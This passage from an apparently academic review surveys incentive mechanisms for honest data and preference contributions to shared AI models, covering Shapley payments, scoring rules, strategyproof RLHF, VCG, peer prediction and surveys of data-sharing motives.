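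The proof extends this to every group. A marginal contribution is the value of a group with the contributor minus its value without, and only the former depends on what the contributor submits. Honest data give it the highest expected value whichever group the contributor joins, so they also maximise the average. The argument needs several assumptions:

- all contributors accept the same Bayesian model, including its starting probabilities and how each dataset relates to what the model estimates;
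- they believe that the validation set fits this model;
- they believe that everyone else's data fit it too, as they would if the others were honest;
- each contributor submits only one dataset;
- the mediator is trustworthy.

Under these assumptions, honesty is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by misreporting while the others are honest. Anyone whose false data changed the model's conclusions would expect to lose. Contributors are honest if they submit data that capture what they know, so they may correct a faulty reading. The analysis assumes that nobody can use A's trick with two names. Sim and colleagues think this is realistic because a mediator can check a business registration number.

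They tested the mechanism mainly with three contributors, one of whom tried five kinds of dishonesty: withholding half the data, adding noise to the outputs, adding noise to the inputs, submitting three copies, and adding invented examples with wrong labels. This contributor earned the most by being honest on an artificial dataset, heart-disease records and data on a power plant's output. But on images of blood cells, submitting three copies earned slightly more than honesty. In a version with six contributors, copying earned 1.167 and honesty earned 1.160. The researchers attribute this to the model starting with too much uncertainty, which the copies reduced. With 20 contributors and the artificial data, copying and honesty earned almost the same.

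The guarantee also weakened when its assumptions failed, though small departures did little damage. As the researchers added noise to the validation set, contributors could earn more by withholding data or adding noise to it than by being honest, because less confident predictions lose less when the outcomes are erratic. When another contributor's data contained many errors, copying data could also be profitable, because the copies outweighed the errors.

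If there is no independent validation set, the mediator can hold back part of each contributor's data and use it to score the other contributors. It must not score contributors on their own held-back data, because they could invent data in which one part predicts the other well. In the tests, honesty was rewarded most when the mediator held back a quarter of each dataset. When it held back half, copying was rewarded on the artificial dataset.

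### Comparing each contributor's data with everyone else's

*A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring each contributor against the others' data instead of a validation set. Suppose the contributors supply rainfall readings. For each contributor, the mechanism picks one of the others' readings at random, say 12 mm. It then uses the contributor's data to predict what proportion of the others' remaining readings are 12 mm or less. The contributor's loss is the square of the error. The method is named after the Cramér–von Mises test, which compares proportions in a similar way to judge whether two samples come from the same distribution.

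If m contributors share a budget B, each receives (B/m) × (1 − loss). With ten contributors and a budget of £1,000, a contributor whose data imply a proportion of 60% when the true figure is 70% has a loss of 0.01 and receives £99. If the contributor had invented data that implied 30%, the loss would be 0.16 and the payment £84.

The mechanism rewards honesty because it makes the best possible prediction from the data it receives, assuming they are genuine. False data can only make that prediction worse on average, and more genuine data improve it. Honest reporting is therefore a Nash equilibrium if all the data are independent draws from one unknown distribution and the organiser can say in advance how likely each possible distribution is.

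Few organisers could do that for text or images, so a simpler version uses the actual proportions in the contributor's data combined with some of the others' data. Misreporting may then reduce the expected loss slightly, but by no more than ¼(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the numbers of items on the contributor's side of the comparison and on the other side. With 500 items on each side, the limit is 0.001. For text and images, software converts each item into a list of numbers, and the mechanism averages the loss over those numbers.

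In simulated coin tosses, invented tosses always increased the loss, whereas at least one kind of invention improved the score under each of three standard statistical comparisons. The researchers also tested the simpler version on real data. When a contributor with 500 genuine questions about encyclopaedia articles added 500 written by Llama 3.2-1B, a small language model, the average loss rose from 0.0003 to 0.0011. When 1,000 generated photographs of flowers were added to 1,000 real ones, it rose from 0.0002 to 0.0032. The standard comparisons also detected these fakes. The experiments do not cover stronger models, which might produce fakes much closer to the real distribution.

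A bigger weakness is that the payments depend too little on how much data someone contributes. At £100 per contributor, adding the 500 invented questions would cost the cheat 8p. For a quantity such as rainfall, and with a large pool to compare against, ten honest readings would earn at least £98.30 on average, and a thousand could not earn more than £100. Somebody who submitted nothing would still earn about £92, because predicting one half every time gives an average loss of only 1/12. So contributors do best by reporting honestly, but they have little reason to collect data. Clinton and colleagues adapt the rule for data that are costly to collect, but their version works only if one more item raises the expected payment by at least the cost of collecting it. A steeper penalty would strengthen the incentive, but it could make some payments negative, so contributors would have to risk their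 own money.

False names would be very profitable, because a contributor who added an eleventh name would reduce each payment to at most £91 but collect two of them. The guarantee also fails if many contributors fabricate their data in the same way, since an honest dataset would then look like an outlier.

### Paying in access

Some contributors want a better model more than money. *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of hospitals that pool patient data to predict diabetes. The project may have no income to share, and an entry fee could exclude a hospital that has valuable data but little money. The paper proposes that a mediator instead give the full model to the largest contributor and weaker versions to the others, in line with their Shapley values. The mediator makes the weaker versions by adding random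 noise to the pooled data before training.

Suppose three hospitals have Shapley values of 30, 20 and 10 in a model worth 60 to each of them. If the mediator gives the largest contributor the full model and the others versions worth proportionally less, the hospitals receive models worth 60, 40 and 20. The total is 120, more than the value of a single model, because, as *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) also points out, a model can be copied for free. Full copies for all three would have been worth 180, so the mediator withholds 60 in value to give the hospitals a reason to contribute.

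Clinton and colleagues also have a version that rewards contributors with more of the others' data when their own data match the pool better. An honest participant can expect only half the improvement that full access would bring.

Rewarding contributors with better access is hard to reconcile with a resource open to all. Under the fairness conditions in the hospital scheme, a party that adds nothing receives a worthless model, and most users of a public world model would add nothing. If the organiser instead publishes the full model, better access is no longer a reward. The arrangement suits a club good, from which non-members can be excluded. It would also fit poorly with davidad's plan, because anyone with a weaker version would be checking an AI's proposals against predictions the organiser had deliberately made worse.

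Rewarding contributors with access to the model also weakens the incentive to be honest. The largest contributor already gets the full model, so it has no reason to supply more data than it needs to stay the largest. The 2020 scheme values data by how much they reduce uncertainty about the model, one of the measures that contributors can inflate by submitting copies.

### Costs, secrecy, budgets and unusual data

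To calculate exact Shapley values, an organiser must value the model for every group of contributors, and n contributors can form 2ⁿ groups. In the slowest of the 2026 experiments, valuing the model for the eight groups that three contributors can form took about an hour. At that speed, the million or so groups for 20 contributors would take 15 years. Sampling reduces the number of valuations to roughly n log n. Individual payments become less precise, but the estimates are right on average, so the honesty guarantee still holds. The mechanism is meant for a few hospitals or firms. An organiser with thousands of contributors could divide a world model into parts, perhaps one for each power station, and share out the value of each part separately. The fourth fairness condition means this gives the right totals if the parts' values add up, but not if a model of one station makes a model of another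 more useful.

Keeping a validation set secret is awkward for a project that wants the public to inspect its work. The mediator could publish the set after paying the contributors, so that they could check the calculation, but it would then need a new set for the next round. People may also disagree about what the set should contain. In an example from the 2020 paper, one hospital most wants accurate predictions for women and another for young patients, and no mix of test patients is neutral between them. A public weather service could hold back some of its own rainfall readings for validation, but the owner of a private power station may have the only records of its breakdowns, and the owner is the contributor whom the organiser needs to check.

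Logarithmic scores have no upper limit, so to stay within its budget the mediator has to cap payments and set the exchange rate between scores and money before anyone submits data. If it sets the rate afterwards, contributors can affect the rate through what they submit, and the proof that honesty is their best strategy no longer holds. The cap also weakens the guarantee, because contributors still cannot expect to gain from dishonesty but may not lose from it either. In one test with a cap, three copies of a dataset earned exactly as much as the honest original.

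Unusual data are the hardest case for a method that compares contributors with one another. Suppose nine of the ten rainfall contributors live in the lowlands, where 70% of readings are 12 mm or less, and the tenth lives in the mountains, where 20% are. The tenth contributor earns £75 for honest data, which have a loss of 0.25, but could earn £99 by inventing lowland readings.

The hidden validation set handles this better. Contributors can tell the mediator in advance how their data differ from the rest, and the Shapley value rewards them for covering what others do not. But the mountain readings will earn little if the validation set comes only from the lowlands. Similarly, a firm with the only records of how a power station fails in an extreme heatwave would earn little if the validation set covered only ordinary summers. To pay that firm properly, the mediator would need to know that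 heatwaves matter, and have its own data on one, before seeing the firm's records.

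## Theory: getting honest statements of preference

A hidden validation set works for predictions about rainfall or breakdowns because someone can eventually check what happened. A scoring rule can't be applied to a resident's claim that a new power line is unbearable, because no later measurement will show whether the claim is true. A resident may get the line moved by exaggerating.

### Averages and medians

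Suppose five people are deciding how cautious a public AI system should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and their ideal levels are 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9. If the organiser takes the average, the result is 5. The person who wants 6 can report 10 instead, which raises the average to 5.8. If everyone keeps adjusting their report to bring the average closer to their own ideal, the reports settle at 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10. The average is again 5, but the reports no longer show what four of the five people want.

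The median of the ideal levels is also 5, and the lie doesn't change it. To move the median, the person at 6 would have to report a number below 5, which would move the result further from 6. In general, people can only move the median away from their own ideal level. The median is therefore strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misstating what they want. This result goes back to the economist Hervé Moulin in 1980, and it also holds for groups, in that no group can lie in a way that benefits all its members (Hao and Duan, 2026, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*).

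The result requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has one ideal level and likes other levels less the further they are from it in either direction. If the person at 9 instead thought half-measures were the worst choice and preferred 3 to 5, they would gain by reporting 2, because that would move the median from 5 to 3.

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved what is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order, a strategyproof rule that always picks one option must either follow the same voter every time or only ever choose between the same two options. The theorem doesn't rule out the median because single-peaked preferences exclude some rankings, such as 9 first, 3 second and 5 last.

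Choosing at random is another way to get honest reports. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers random dictatorships for AI systems, along with rules under which people vote on each issue separately. Under a random dictatorship, the organiser in the example would draw one of the five people at random and adopt their ideal level. Nobody has a reason to lie, since a report matters only if its author is drawn. But the system would have a one in five chance of ending up at 9 and the same chance of ending up at 2.

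### How a reward model counts votes

AI developers seldom ask people for a number. They collect preference comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one, and use them to train a reward model that gives every response a score r. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that a person picks response A over response B with probability

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

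If two responses have equal scores, each has an even chance of being chosen, and a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. The developer then trains the AI system to produce responses with high scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

When people disagree, the procedure acts as a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that it implicitly uses the Borda count, which ranks options by how many pairwise comparisons they win. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. If everyone compares every pair, red wins 7 comparisons and blue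 wins 6, even though three people like blue best.

Two of those three can change the result. When they have to choose between red and green, they pick green, which they like least:

| Colour | Contests won with honest answers | Contests won if two people lie |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 7 | 5 |
| Blue | 6 | 6 |
| Green | 2 | 4 |

Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that annotators, the people who supply the comparisons, have an incentive to misreport. To act on it, they must know how the developer combines their answers, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) observes. A worker who labels AI responses for an hourly wage may not know the rule or care about the result. A shared preference model would be more vulnerable to misreporting, because the public would expect to see the rule and many contributors would have a stake in the result.

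### Strategyproof training without payments

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied what must be given up to remove this incentive. They assume that each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response. One of their examples can be put in terms of helpfulness and caution. Labeller 1 cares only about helpfulness and labeller 2 only about caution. Response A scores ½ on both features, while response B scores ¾ on helpfulness and 0 on caution. The two labellers' rewards add up to 1 for A and ¾ for B, so a system that maximises the total picks A. But if labeller 1 pretends to dislike caution as much as labeller 2 likes it, their weights on caution cancel out and the system picks B. Labeller 1 then gets ¾ instead of ½, and labeller 2 gets 0 instead of ½.

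With more labellers, the damage can be much worse. In the worst case, one labeller who disagrees with everyone else can destroy almost all the benefit by pretending to have a strong view on a feature that matters to nobody.

Making the system fully strategyproof can also greatly reduce the benefit it achieves. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average benefit, however much data it has. For a thousand labellers, that is 0.1%. The proof treats the training method as a voting rule, so that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. The theorem leaves only methods that follow one labeller, which fail when the others want the opposite, and methods that choose between two fixed actions, which fail when both are worthless to everyone. These are worst cases, and the loss may be far smaller in ordinary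 disagreements.

To do better, they restrict the problem, as single-peakedness does for the median. They assume that the AI system can set its average level of each feature independently of the others. Their method then has four steps:

- estimate each labeller's weights from that person's comparisons, with a margin of error;
- take the median weight for each feature across labellers;
- work out how good each policy would be under the least favourable medians that the margins of error allow;
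- choose the policy that does best on this pessimistic measure.

If the estimates were perfect, this would amount to a majority vote on whether to have as much or as little of each feature as possible, and no labeller could gain by lying. With imperfect estimates, a labeller may still gain a little by lying, but the upper limit on that gain is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons per labeller, so four times as many comparisons halve it.

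The independence assumption is strong. An assistant that refuses more requests will usually be less helpful, so the people who set its level of caution are also deciding how helpful it is. The median also does not reflect how much people care. The guarantee of near-optimal results relies on the median weight approaching the average as labellers are added. If two-thirds of the public gave a feature a weight of 1 and one-third gave it −10, the median would stay at 1 and the average at −2.67, however many labellers there were.

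The guarantee also suits a small panel better than a whole population. Part of the possible loss in quality grows in proportion to k/√n, where k is the number of labellers and n is the number of comparisons each one makes. If the number of labellers doubles, each must therefore make four times as many comparisons to keep that part constant. A shared preference model would instead have millions of people answering a few questions each.

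### Charging people for their effect on others

If money can change hands, an organiser can take account of how strongly people feel. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which economists developed in the 1960s and 1970s, charges people for the costs that their preferences impose on everyone else. It normally requires people to state those costs in money. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, estimate them from comparisons instead, using the Bradley–Terry model. The planner chooses the option â with the lowest total estimated cost, and person i's payment is

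pᵢ = minₐ Σⱼ≠ᵢ ĉⱼ(a) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ ĉⱼ(â),

where ĉⱼ(a) is the estimated cost of option a to person j. The first term is what the others would bear if the planner ignored i's wishes, and the second is what they bear under the chosen option. A negative payment is a charge.

In the power line example, going without the line would cost Ana £30 and Ben £20, while building it would cost Cara £40. Building has the lower total cost, so the planner builds. Without Ana, the planner would not have built the line, and Ben would have lost £20 instead of Cara losing £40. Ana therefore pays the £20 difference, and by the same reasoning Ben pays £10. Cara pays nothing. If she claimed that the line would cost her £60, she would stop it and avoid a £40 loss, but she would owe £50 for the cost to Ana and Ben.

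Landolt and colleagues apply the mechanism to households that cut their heating when the grid is short of power. Because the planner is buying a service, the first term must cover only plans that leave household i out. The printed formula omits this condition, without which no household could receive a positive payment. When the condition is included, each household receives the amount that its cuts save the others.

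In a simulation, each household answered 1,000 comparison questions, and one household answered as if its cost parameters were 0.2 higher than their true values (true values ranged from 0.1 to 0.5). If the operator paid households their estimated costs, the household could gain up to 0.22 by lying. Under VCG, it could gain at most 0.01. As with the median method, the possible gain shrinks with the square root of the number of questions.

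The guarantee requires each person to answer more than d(d + 1)/2 questions, where d is the number of features their preferences depend on. That threshold is six for a household with three rooms, but 5,050 for a person whose views on AI behaviour depend on 100 features.

Money causes problems of its own. The planner's payments and charges need not balance, as Landolt and colleagues acknowledge. Cara gets no compensation for a line that costs her £40, and a richer neighbour could have afforded to stop it. The mechanism is also open to collusion. Suppose the line were worth only £10 each to Ana and Ben. If both claimed £50, the planner would build it and neither would pay anything, because either claim alone would outweigh Cara's £40. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they think these are often impractical, and a public body seems unlikely to charge citizens for an opinion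 that changes a decision.

### Reweighting contributors over time

Hao and Duan pay contributors in influence instead. In their system, workers report how likely it is that one of two AI responses is right, and the platform averages the reports using a weight for each worker. Once the platform learns the truth, it updates the weights:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × squared error),

where α sets how quickly weights fall, and the error is the gap between the report and the outcome (1 or 0). A worker who believes 0.6 and reports it expects a squared error of 0.24. Reporting 1 instead would raise that to 0.40. This is the quadratic scoring rule, with influence as the reward.

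Whether a rule rewards honesty depends on its exact form. Hao and Duan describe a cruder rule that gives a worker a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 for one within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A worker who believes the outcome will be 1 with probability 0.6 expects a weight of 0.3 for reporting honestly and 0.6 for reporting 0.8 or more.

In a simulation with five workers and 500 rounds, the most accurate worker ended up with over 90% of the total weight. The method also did better than the median and the other methods tested when used to fine-tune GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to recognise when a radio channel was busy. If the platform's check on the truth is wrong with probability ε, a worker's best report differs from their honest one by at most ε.

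The reports that Hao and Duan call preferences are forecasts. For example, one of their questions is whether a certain road is congested between 5:20 and 5:40 pm, which sensors in the road surface can later confirm. The method would suit the parts of a shared world model that cover traffic or power stations. But no sensor can check the reports in a shared preference model, and it would make no sense to give one citizen 90% of the weight for being the most accurate about what the public wants.

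When the truth is unknown, some platforms estimate it from workers' answers and give more weight to workers whose answers are close to the estimate. Hao and Duan prove that this doesn't make honesty the best strategy either, because workers can gain weight by siding with the majority.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction tries to reward people for answers that nobody can check, without simply rewarding agreement. It relies on people's own views affecting what they expect others to think. In the original version, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published in 2005, the organiser needs to know these expectations in advance.

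Suppose the question is whether a certain AI response is acceptable. People who find it acceptable expect 80% of others to agree, and people who don't still expect 60% of others to find it acceptable. If the organiser paid for matching another person's answer, the second group would do best to lie. Under peer prediction, the organiser treats an answer of "acceptable" as a forecast of 0.8, and "unacceptable" as a forecast of 0.6, that a randomly chosen other person will say "acceptable". It then applies the logarithmic scoring rule. A person who honestly says "unacceptable" expects a score of

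0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 = −0.67,

while lying would bring 0.6 ln 0.8 + 0.4 ln 0.2 = −0.78. A fixed fee can make the payments positive. So the sincere minority does best to be honest, provided that others are honest and the organiser has the right figures.

The method fails if people coordinate. If everyone says "acceptable" without reading the response, each scores ln 0.8 = −0.22. That is better than anyone can expect from answering honestly, including people who find the response acceptable, whose expected score is −0.50. This can happen without an agreement, because anyone who suspects that the others are clicking "acceptable" has an incentive to do the same.

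*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) describes a version that tests AI models without needing the figures in advance. An "expert" model predicts one participant's answer before and after seeing another's. The participant whose answer it saw earns the improvement in the prediction's logarithmic score, as under Hanson's market scoring rule. This rewards informative answers to questions of fact, but it's less clear that one person's taste in AI responses should help predict another's.

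### The Bayesian truth serum

The behavioural scientist Drazen Prelec proposed another way to do without the organiser's figures, in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer then earns

ln(actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. If 60% of people say "acceptable" and they had predicted 45%, everyone who said so earns ln(0.6/0.45) = 0.29. If they all predicted 55% for "unacceptable", the 40% who chose it get ln(0.4/0.55) = −0.32. A second score rewards accurate predictions, so that people have a reason to take them seriously. A prediction of 45% and 55% loses 0.05.

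The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. People tend to treat their own view as evidence that others share it, so they expect it to be more common than the average person predicts. Answering honestly therefore gives them the highest expected score, as long as there are many respondents, the others are honest, and everyone reasons from the same starting beliefs.

People who sincerely hold a minority view can score well. If 10% of people give an answer and the average prediction was 5%, each of them scores ln 2 = 0.69. But if a small group campaigns so loudly that everyone predicts 20% will give its answer, and only 10% do, each of them scores −0.69. Members who knew this would have a reason to hide their view.

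The truth serum does little to prevent lazy agreement. If the two scores have equal weight, the average total across all respondents is always zero. So if everyone clicks the first option and predicts that everyone else will too, they score as well on average as they would by thinking hard, with less effort.

False names are a more serious weakness, because a geometric mean is sensitive to very small numbers. Among 100 respondents, a single prediction under a false name that only one in a billion will answer "acceptable" raises the score for that answer from 0.29 to 0.49. The prediction itself would score terribly, but the person who made it loses nothing unless the organiser can collect the loss.

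Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan are developing a peer-agreement scheme for preference comparisons, meant to reward both effort and honesty (*Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*). They set out three properties such a scheme should have, but so far only "hope to prove" that theirs has them.

### Checking and paying annotators

An organiser who employs annotators can check their work directly. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator who judges a share η of the comparisons carefully and flips a coin for the rest. The organiser wants to estimate η.

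Checking annotators by having an expert repeat some of their comparisons works badly when people legitimately disagree. Suppose each response pair divides opinion 70 to 30, and the expert and a careful annotator each choose as a random member of the population would. They will agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while someone flipping coins would agree with the expert 50% of the time, so it takes many checks to tell the careful annotator from the coin flipper. On three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, an employer would need to check roughly 100 to 500 comparisons per annotator, even under optimistic assumptions, and an employer who could afford that might as well have the experts do the annotation.

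An alternative is to show annotators some of the same pairs twice. Annotators who choose at random repeat their answer half the time, while careful annotators nearly always do, whether or not anyone else shares their taste. Checking for repeated answers can therefore identify careless workers without also flagging a sincere minority.

The test assumes that careless annotators answer at random. An annotator who always picks the longer response would pass with a perfect score, as would one who lies consistently to steer the model. Swapping the order of the two responses would catch annotators who always click on the left, but it wouldn't catch either of these.

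Liu and colleagues then compare two kinds of contract. One pays a bonus if the annotator's consistency exceeds a threshold, and the other pays in proportion to consistency. Both fall short of what an employer could achieve by observing effort directly, because the employer has to compensate annotators for the risk that bad luck in the check will cut their pay. With n repeated pairs, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n under the proportional contract, but only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus. A hundred times as many checks would cut the shortfall by a factor of 100 under the proportional contract and by somewhat more than 10 under the bonus. No other contract improves on the 1/n rate. If annotators didn't mind risk, a proportional contract could achieve the ideal result with any number of checks.

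Most contributors to a public preference model would have no contract. *Users as Annotators* (2025) considers ordinary, anonymous users, for whom contracts and test questions are not feasible. It proposes showing them responses from two models, one known to be better, and giving more weight to users who tend to prefer the better one. This may identify people who click at random. But somebody has to decide which model is better, and users who sincerely prefer the other model's style would lose influence.

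All these methods also assume that people have a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often don't, especially on questions of value, and that many make up an answer on the spot from cues in the question. In two datasets, they found that inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. An organiser who uses consistency to decide whom to pay or keep therefore also changes which preferences are recorded, and may drop people who are honestly undecided as well as those who are careless.

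## Surveys and experiments on what moves people to contribute

The payment rules in the theory assume that contributors want the highest expected payment. Surveys suggest that scientists who share data mostly want something else, and in some experiments people did less when offered money than when offered nothing.

### What researchers say about sharing data

The longest-running survey on the subject is State of Open Data, which the technology company Digital Science has run every year since 2016 with the data repository Figshare and the publisher Springer Nature. The 2025 edition drew more than 4,700 responses from 151 countries. According to Digital Science's *Longest running study into open research practices shows strong researcher adoption* (2026), 80.9% of respondents supported open data, but 69.2% said they received too little credit for sharing it. Turning a dataset into a shared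 world model that strangers can check takes more work than sharing the data, so researchers may be less willing to do it.

For *The State of Open Data 2023*, Hahnel, Smith and colleagues (2023) asked researchers what would most motivate them to share their data. The survey had 6,091 usable responses. Citations of their papers came first, followed by public benefit and greater visibility for their research. Financial reward came sixth, and a badge for open data came last among the specific motives listed. In an earlier edition that let people choose several motives, 67% chose citations and 56% chose public benefit, according to the trade magazine Machine Design. Two-thirds of those who had already shared data had received some recognition for it, most often a citation. Researchers who complain about credit therefore seem to object more to how little it counts than to getting none.

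The UK Reproducibility Network's *Open Research Programme Survey 2025 Report* (2026) covers 1,408 researchers at 19 universities. Of these, 94% had heard of open data and 62% had practised it, but only 18% thought that open research practices affected hiring or promotion. Yet when asked what would help them do more open research, respondents chose practical help, such as guidance, infrastructure and time, slightly more often than recognition. In the 2023 international survey, only 23% of respondents had ever received support with managing or sharing data. Scientists asked to write formal models would need such help even more.

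Gerstner (2026) writes in *The 2025 State of Open Data report* that a clear majority of respondents strongly supported national rules requiring open data in 2016, but only about 40% did by 2025. Support fell from 63.2% to 27.4% in Australia but only from 59.8% to 54.7% in India. Emery (2026), in *Open data sharing*, relays the report's suggestion that enthusiasm fades once researchers have to comply with unclear guidance and inconsistent standards. Part of the change could also come from differences in who answered each year.

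Greater credit for sharing would not guarantee useful data. Emery quotes the biomedical researcher Melissa Haendel, who says that mandates have produced "data dumping grounds" full of files that nobody can easily reuse. Gerstner warns that dishonest researchers can now generate fake data with AI and says that credit systems should not reward this.

All these surveys probably overstate support, because people who care about open data are more likely to answer questions about it. The British organisers tried to avoid this by having most universities invite people from staff and student records, but found no strong evidence that this made the sample more representative.

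### What the public says and what it does

People's willingness to share personal data depends heavily on who would receive it. *Health data sharing in Germany* describes a telephone survey of 1,004 adults in December 2023. About 57% would share health data with health insurers for medical research, 43% with public research institutions and 29% with private ones. Two-thirds were unwilling to share with technology companies.

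The permissions people actually granted follow a similar order. *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* covers about 4,290 participants in an Australian genetic screening project, who chose which organisations could reuse their samples and data. About 78% allowed universities to do so, 59% governments and 34% companies. This suggests that a university or charity could more easily collect data for a shared preference model than an AI company could, although people may guard their genetic data more closely than their opinions about AI.

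The Australian participants had already given a sample, and giving permission took only a few clicks. Far fewer people follow through when sharing takes more effort. In *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, researchers asked 769 members of an online survey panel to donate their social media data by downloading it from the platforms and uploading it to the researchers' site. While 62% consented, only 21% donated. Another 17% consented but never started the upload, and about 24% started but did not finish. The participants were among the panel's more active members, so the general public would probably donate less.

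*Assessing mobile instant messenger networks with donated data* reports a similar gap for WhatsApp data. Of 3,190 eligible members of a Dutch panel, 929 (29%) said they were willing to share their data and 492 (15%) did. An organiser who relied on stated willingness to plan a preference model would overestimate the number of contributors by a factor of about two in the Dutch case and three in the other.

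Surveys can also make people seem more protective of their data than they are. In 2014, MIT began a project that gave its undergraduates Bitcoin, and economists used the project to test the students' attitudes to privacy. The 3,108 participants chose one of four digital wallets with different privacy features. Stanford News (2017) reported that the order of the wallets on the page seemed to drive many of the choices. The researchers had randomised the order, so a wallet's position was unrelated to its quality.

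Offering the same students a pizza for their friends' email addresses made them far less likely to withhold the real ones. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) concludes that people who say they care about privacy will give up data for convenience or small incentives, or when given reassuring but irrelevant information. Giving the students more information about the trade-offs did not bring their choices closer to their stated preferences.

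A small amount of effort reduced sharing in the donation studies and privacy in the MIT experiment. Panel members who had agreed to share stopped when they had to download a file, and students who wanted privacy took the wallet at the top of the list. An organiser could therefore recruit many more people by making contribution the easiest option. But high participation would then be weak evidence that contributors accepted the loss of privacy, which is a problem for a model meant to represent their preferences.

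### Awards and requests on Wikipedia

Wikipedia is probably the closest thing to a shared world model written by unpaid members of the public, although its articles are prose and cannot calculate what an action would cause. Its editors thank one another for good work by posting small pictures called "barnstars" on each other's user pages. In 2012, the sociologists Michael Restivo and Arnout van de Rijt published an experiment with 200 editors who were among the most productive 1% and had not yet received a barnstar. They gave one to each of 100 editors chosen at random. Over the next 90 days, those editors edited 60% more than the other 100 and were six times as likely to receive further barnstars from other people.

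In a second experiment, published in 2014, Restivo and van de Rijt included less active editors and found that awards increased work only among editors who were already highly productive. Less active editors who received an award were, if anything, more likely to leave.

The economist Jana Gallus had more success with newcomers. She worked with experienced editors of the German-language Wikipedia to create an award for promising new contributors, and chose the recipients at random from 4,007 eligible people over 11 months. Recipients were about 20% more likely than the others to remain active in the following month, and some of the difference lasted through the next four quarters. The award carried no money and went to a pseudonym, so it was very unlikely to help anyone's career. But recipients were named on a public list, and the community seemed to approve of them. Her result may differ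 from the 2014 one because of who gave the award, or because her recipients had only just joined.

Both experiments concern people who had already chosen to edit, whereas Yan Chen, Rosta Farzan and colleagues tried to recruit people who mostly had not. They emailed nearly 4,000 academic economists and asked each to comment on Wikipedia articles close to their own research, a task similar to the reviewing that human experts would do under davidad's plan. With a plain request, 45% said they were willing to comment. When the email mentioned a private benefit, such as the chance that the article would cite their work, that share rose by about six percentage points. Among the experts who went on to comment, a closer match between the article and the person's expertise predicted longer and better contributions.

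For a shared model, the baseline may matter more than the six-point difference. Nearly half of these busy economists agreed to work for free on a subject they knew well. But the request was for only a few comments, whereas the modelling plans would need some experts to contribute year after year.

### Badges for open data

Researchers ranked badges last among their motives, but the best-known study of badges found a large effect. In January 2014, the journal *Psychological Science* began printing a small badge on articles whose authors had made their data public. Mallory Kidwell and colleagues found that fewer than 3% of the journal's articles reported open data before the change, and 39% did in the first half of 2015. Four other psychology journals without badges showed no such rise. Data from articles with badges were also more likely to be where the authors said they were, complete, and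 usable.

The comparison journals make it unlikely that the whole field had changed, but they cannot rule out other changes at *Psychological Science* itself. In the same month, the journal introduced new requirements for disclosing methods and relaxed its length limits. Authors who already favoured openness may also have begun sending their papers there.

Anisa Rowhani-Farid, Adrian Aldcroft and Adrian Barnett ran a randomised trial at the medical journal *BMJ Open*, with 80 articles in each group. Authors in one group received an email offering a badge if they shared their data, and authors in the other received an email that did not mention a badge. Each group shared two datasets.

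The trial was small for an outcome this rare. The estimated odds ratio for sharing with the offer versus without it was 0.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 9. The increase from 3% to 39% in psychology corresponds to an odds ratio of about 21, so the trial's results make an effect that large unlikely in medicine but don't rule out a substantial one. Sharing is also riskier for medical authors, who often have to protect patients' identities, and an offer that arrives when the paper is nearly finished comes too late for them to ask patients for permission.

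A badge therefore seems most likely to work where sharing is already feasible and colleagues will notice it. It would do little to persuade a firm worried about trade secrets. Journals can also require authors to deposit their data, as some do.

### When payment backfires

Motivational crowding-out is the weakening of a person's own reasons to do something when they are offered payment for it. Suppose a volunteer values their interest in reviewing a power station model at 12 and the time and trouble it takes at 10, so they are willing to do it unpaid. If a payment of 1 makes the review feel like a badly paid job and lowers their interest to 8, the total is only 9, and they stop. A payment of 5 would bring the total to 13, and they would start again. In general, a payment p that reduces a person's own motivation by d makes them more willing to contribute only if p is greater than d. Any payment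 makes someone with no interest in the task more willing, because they have no motivation to lose.

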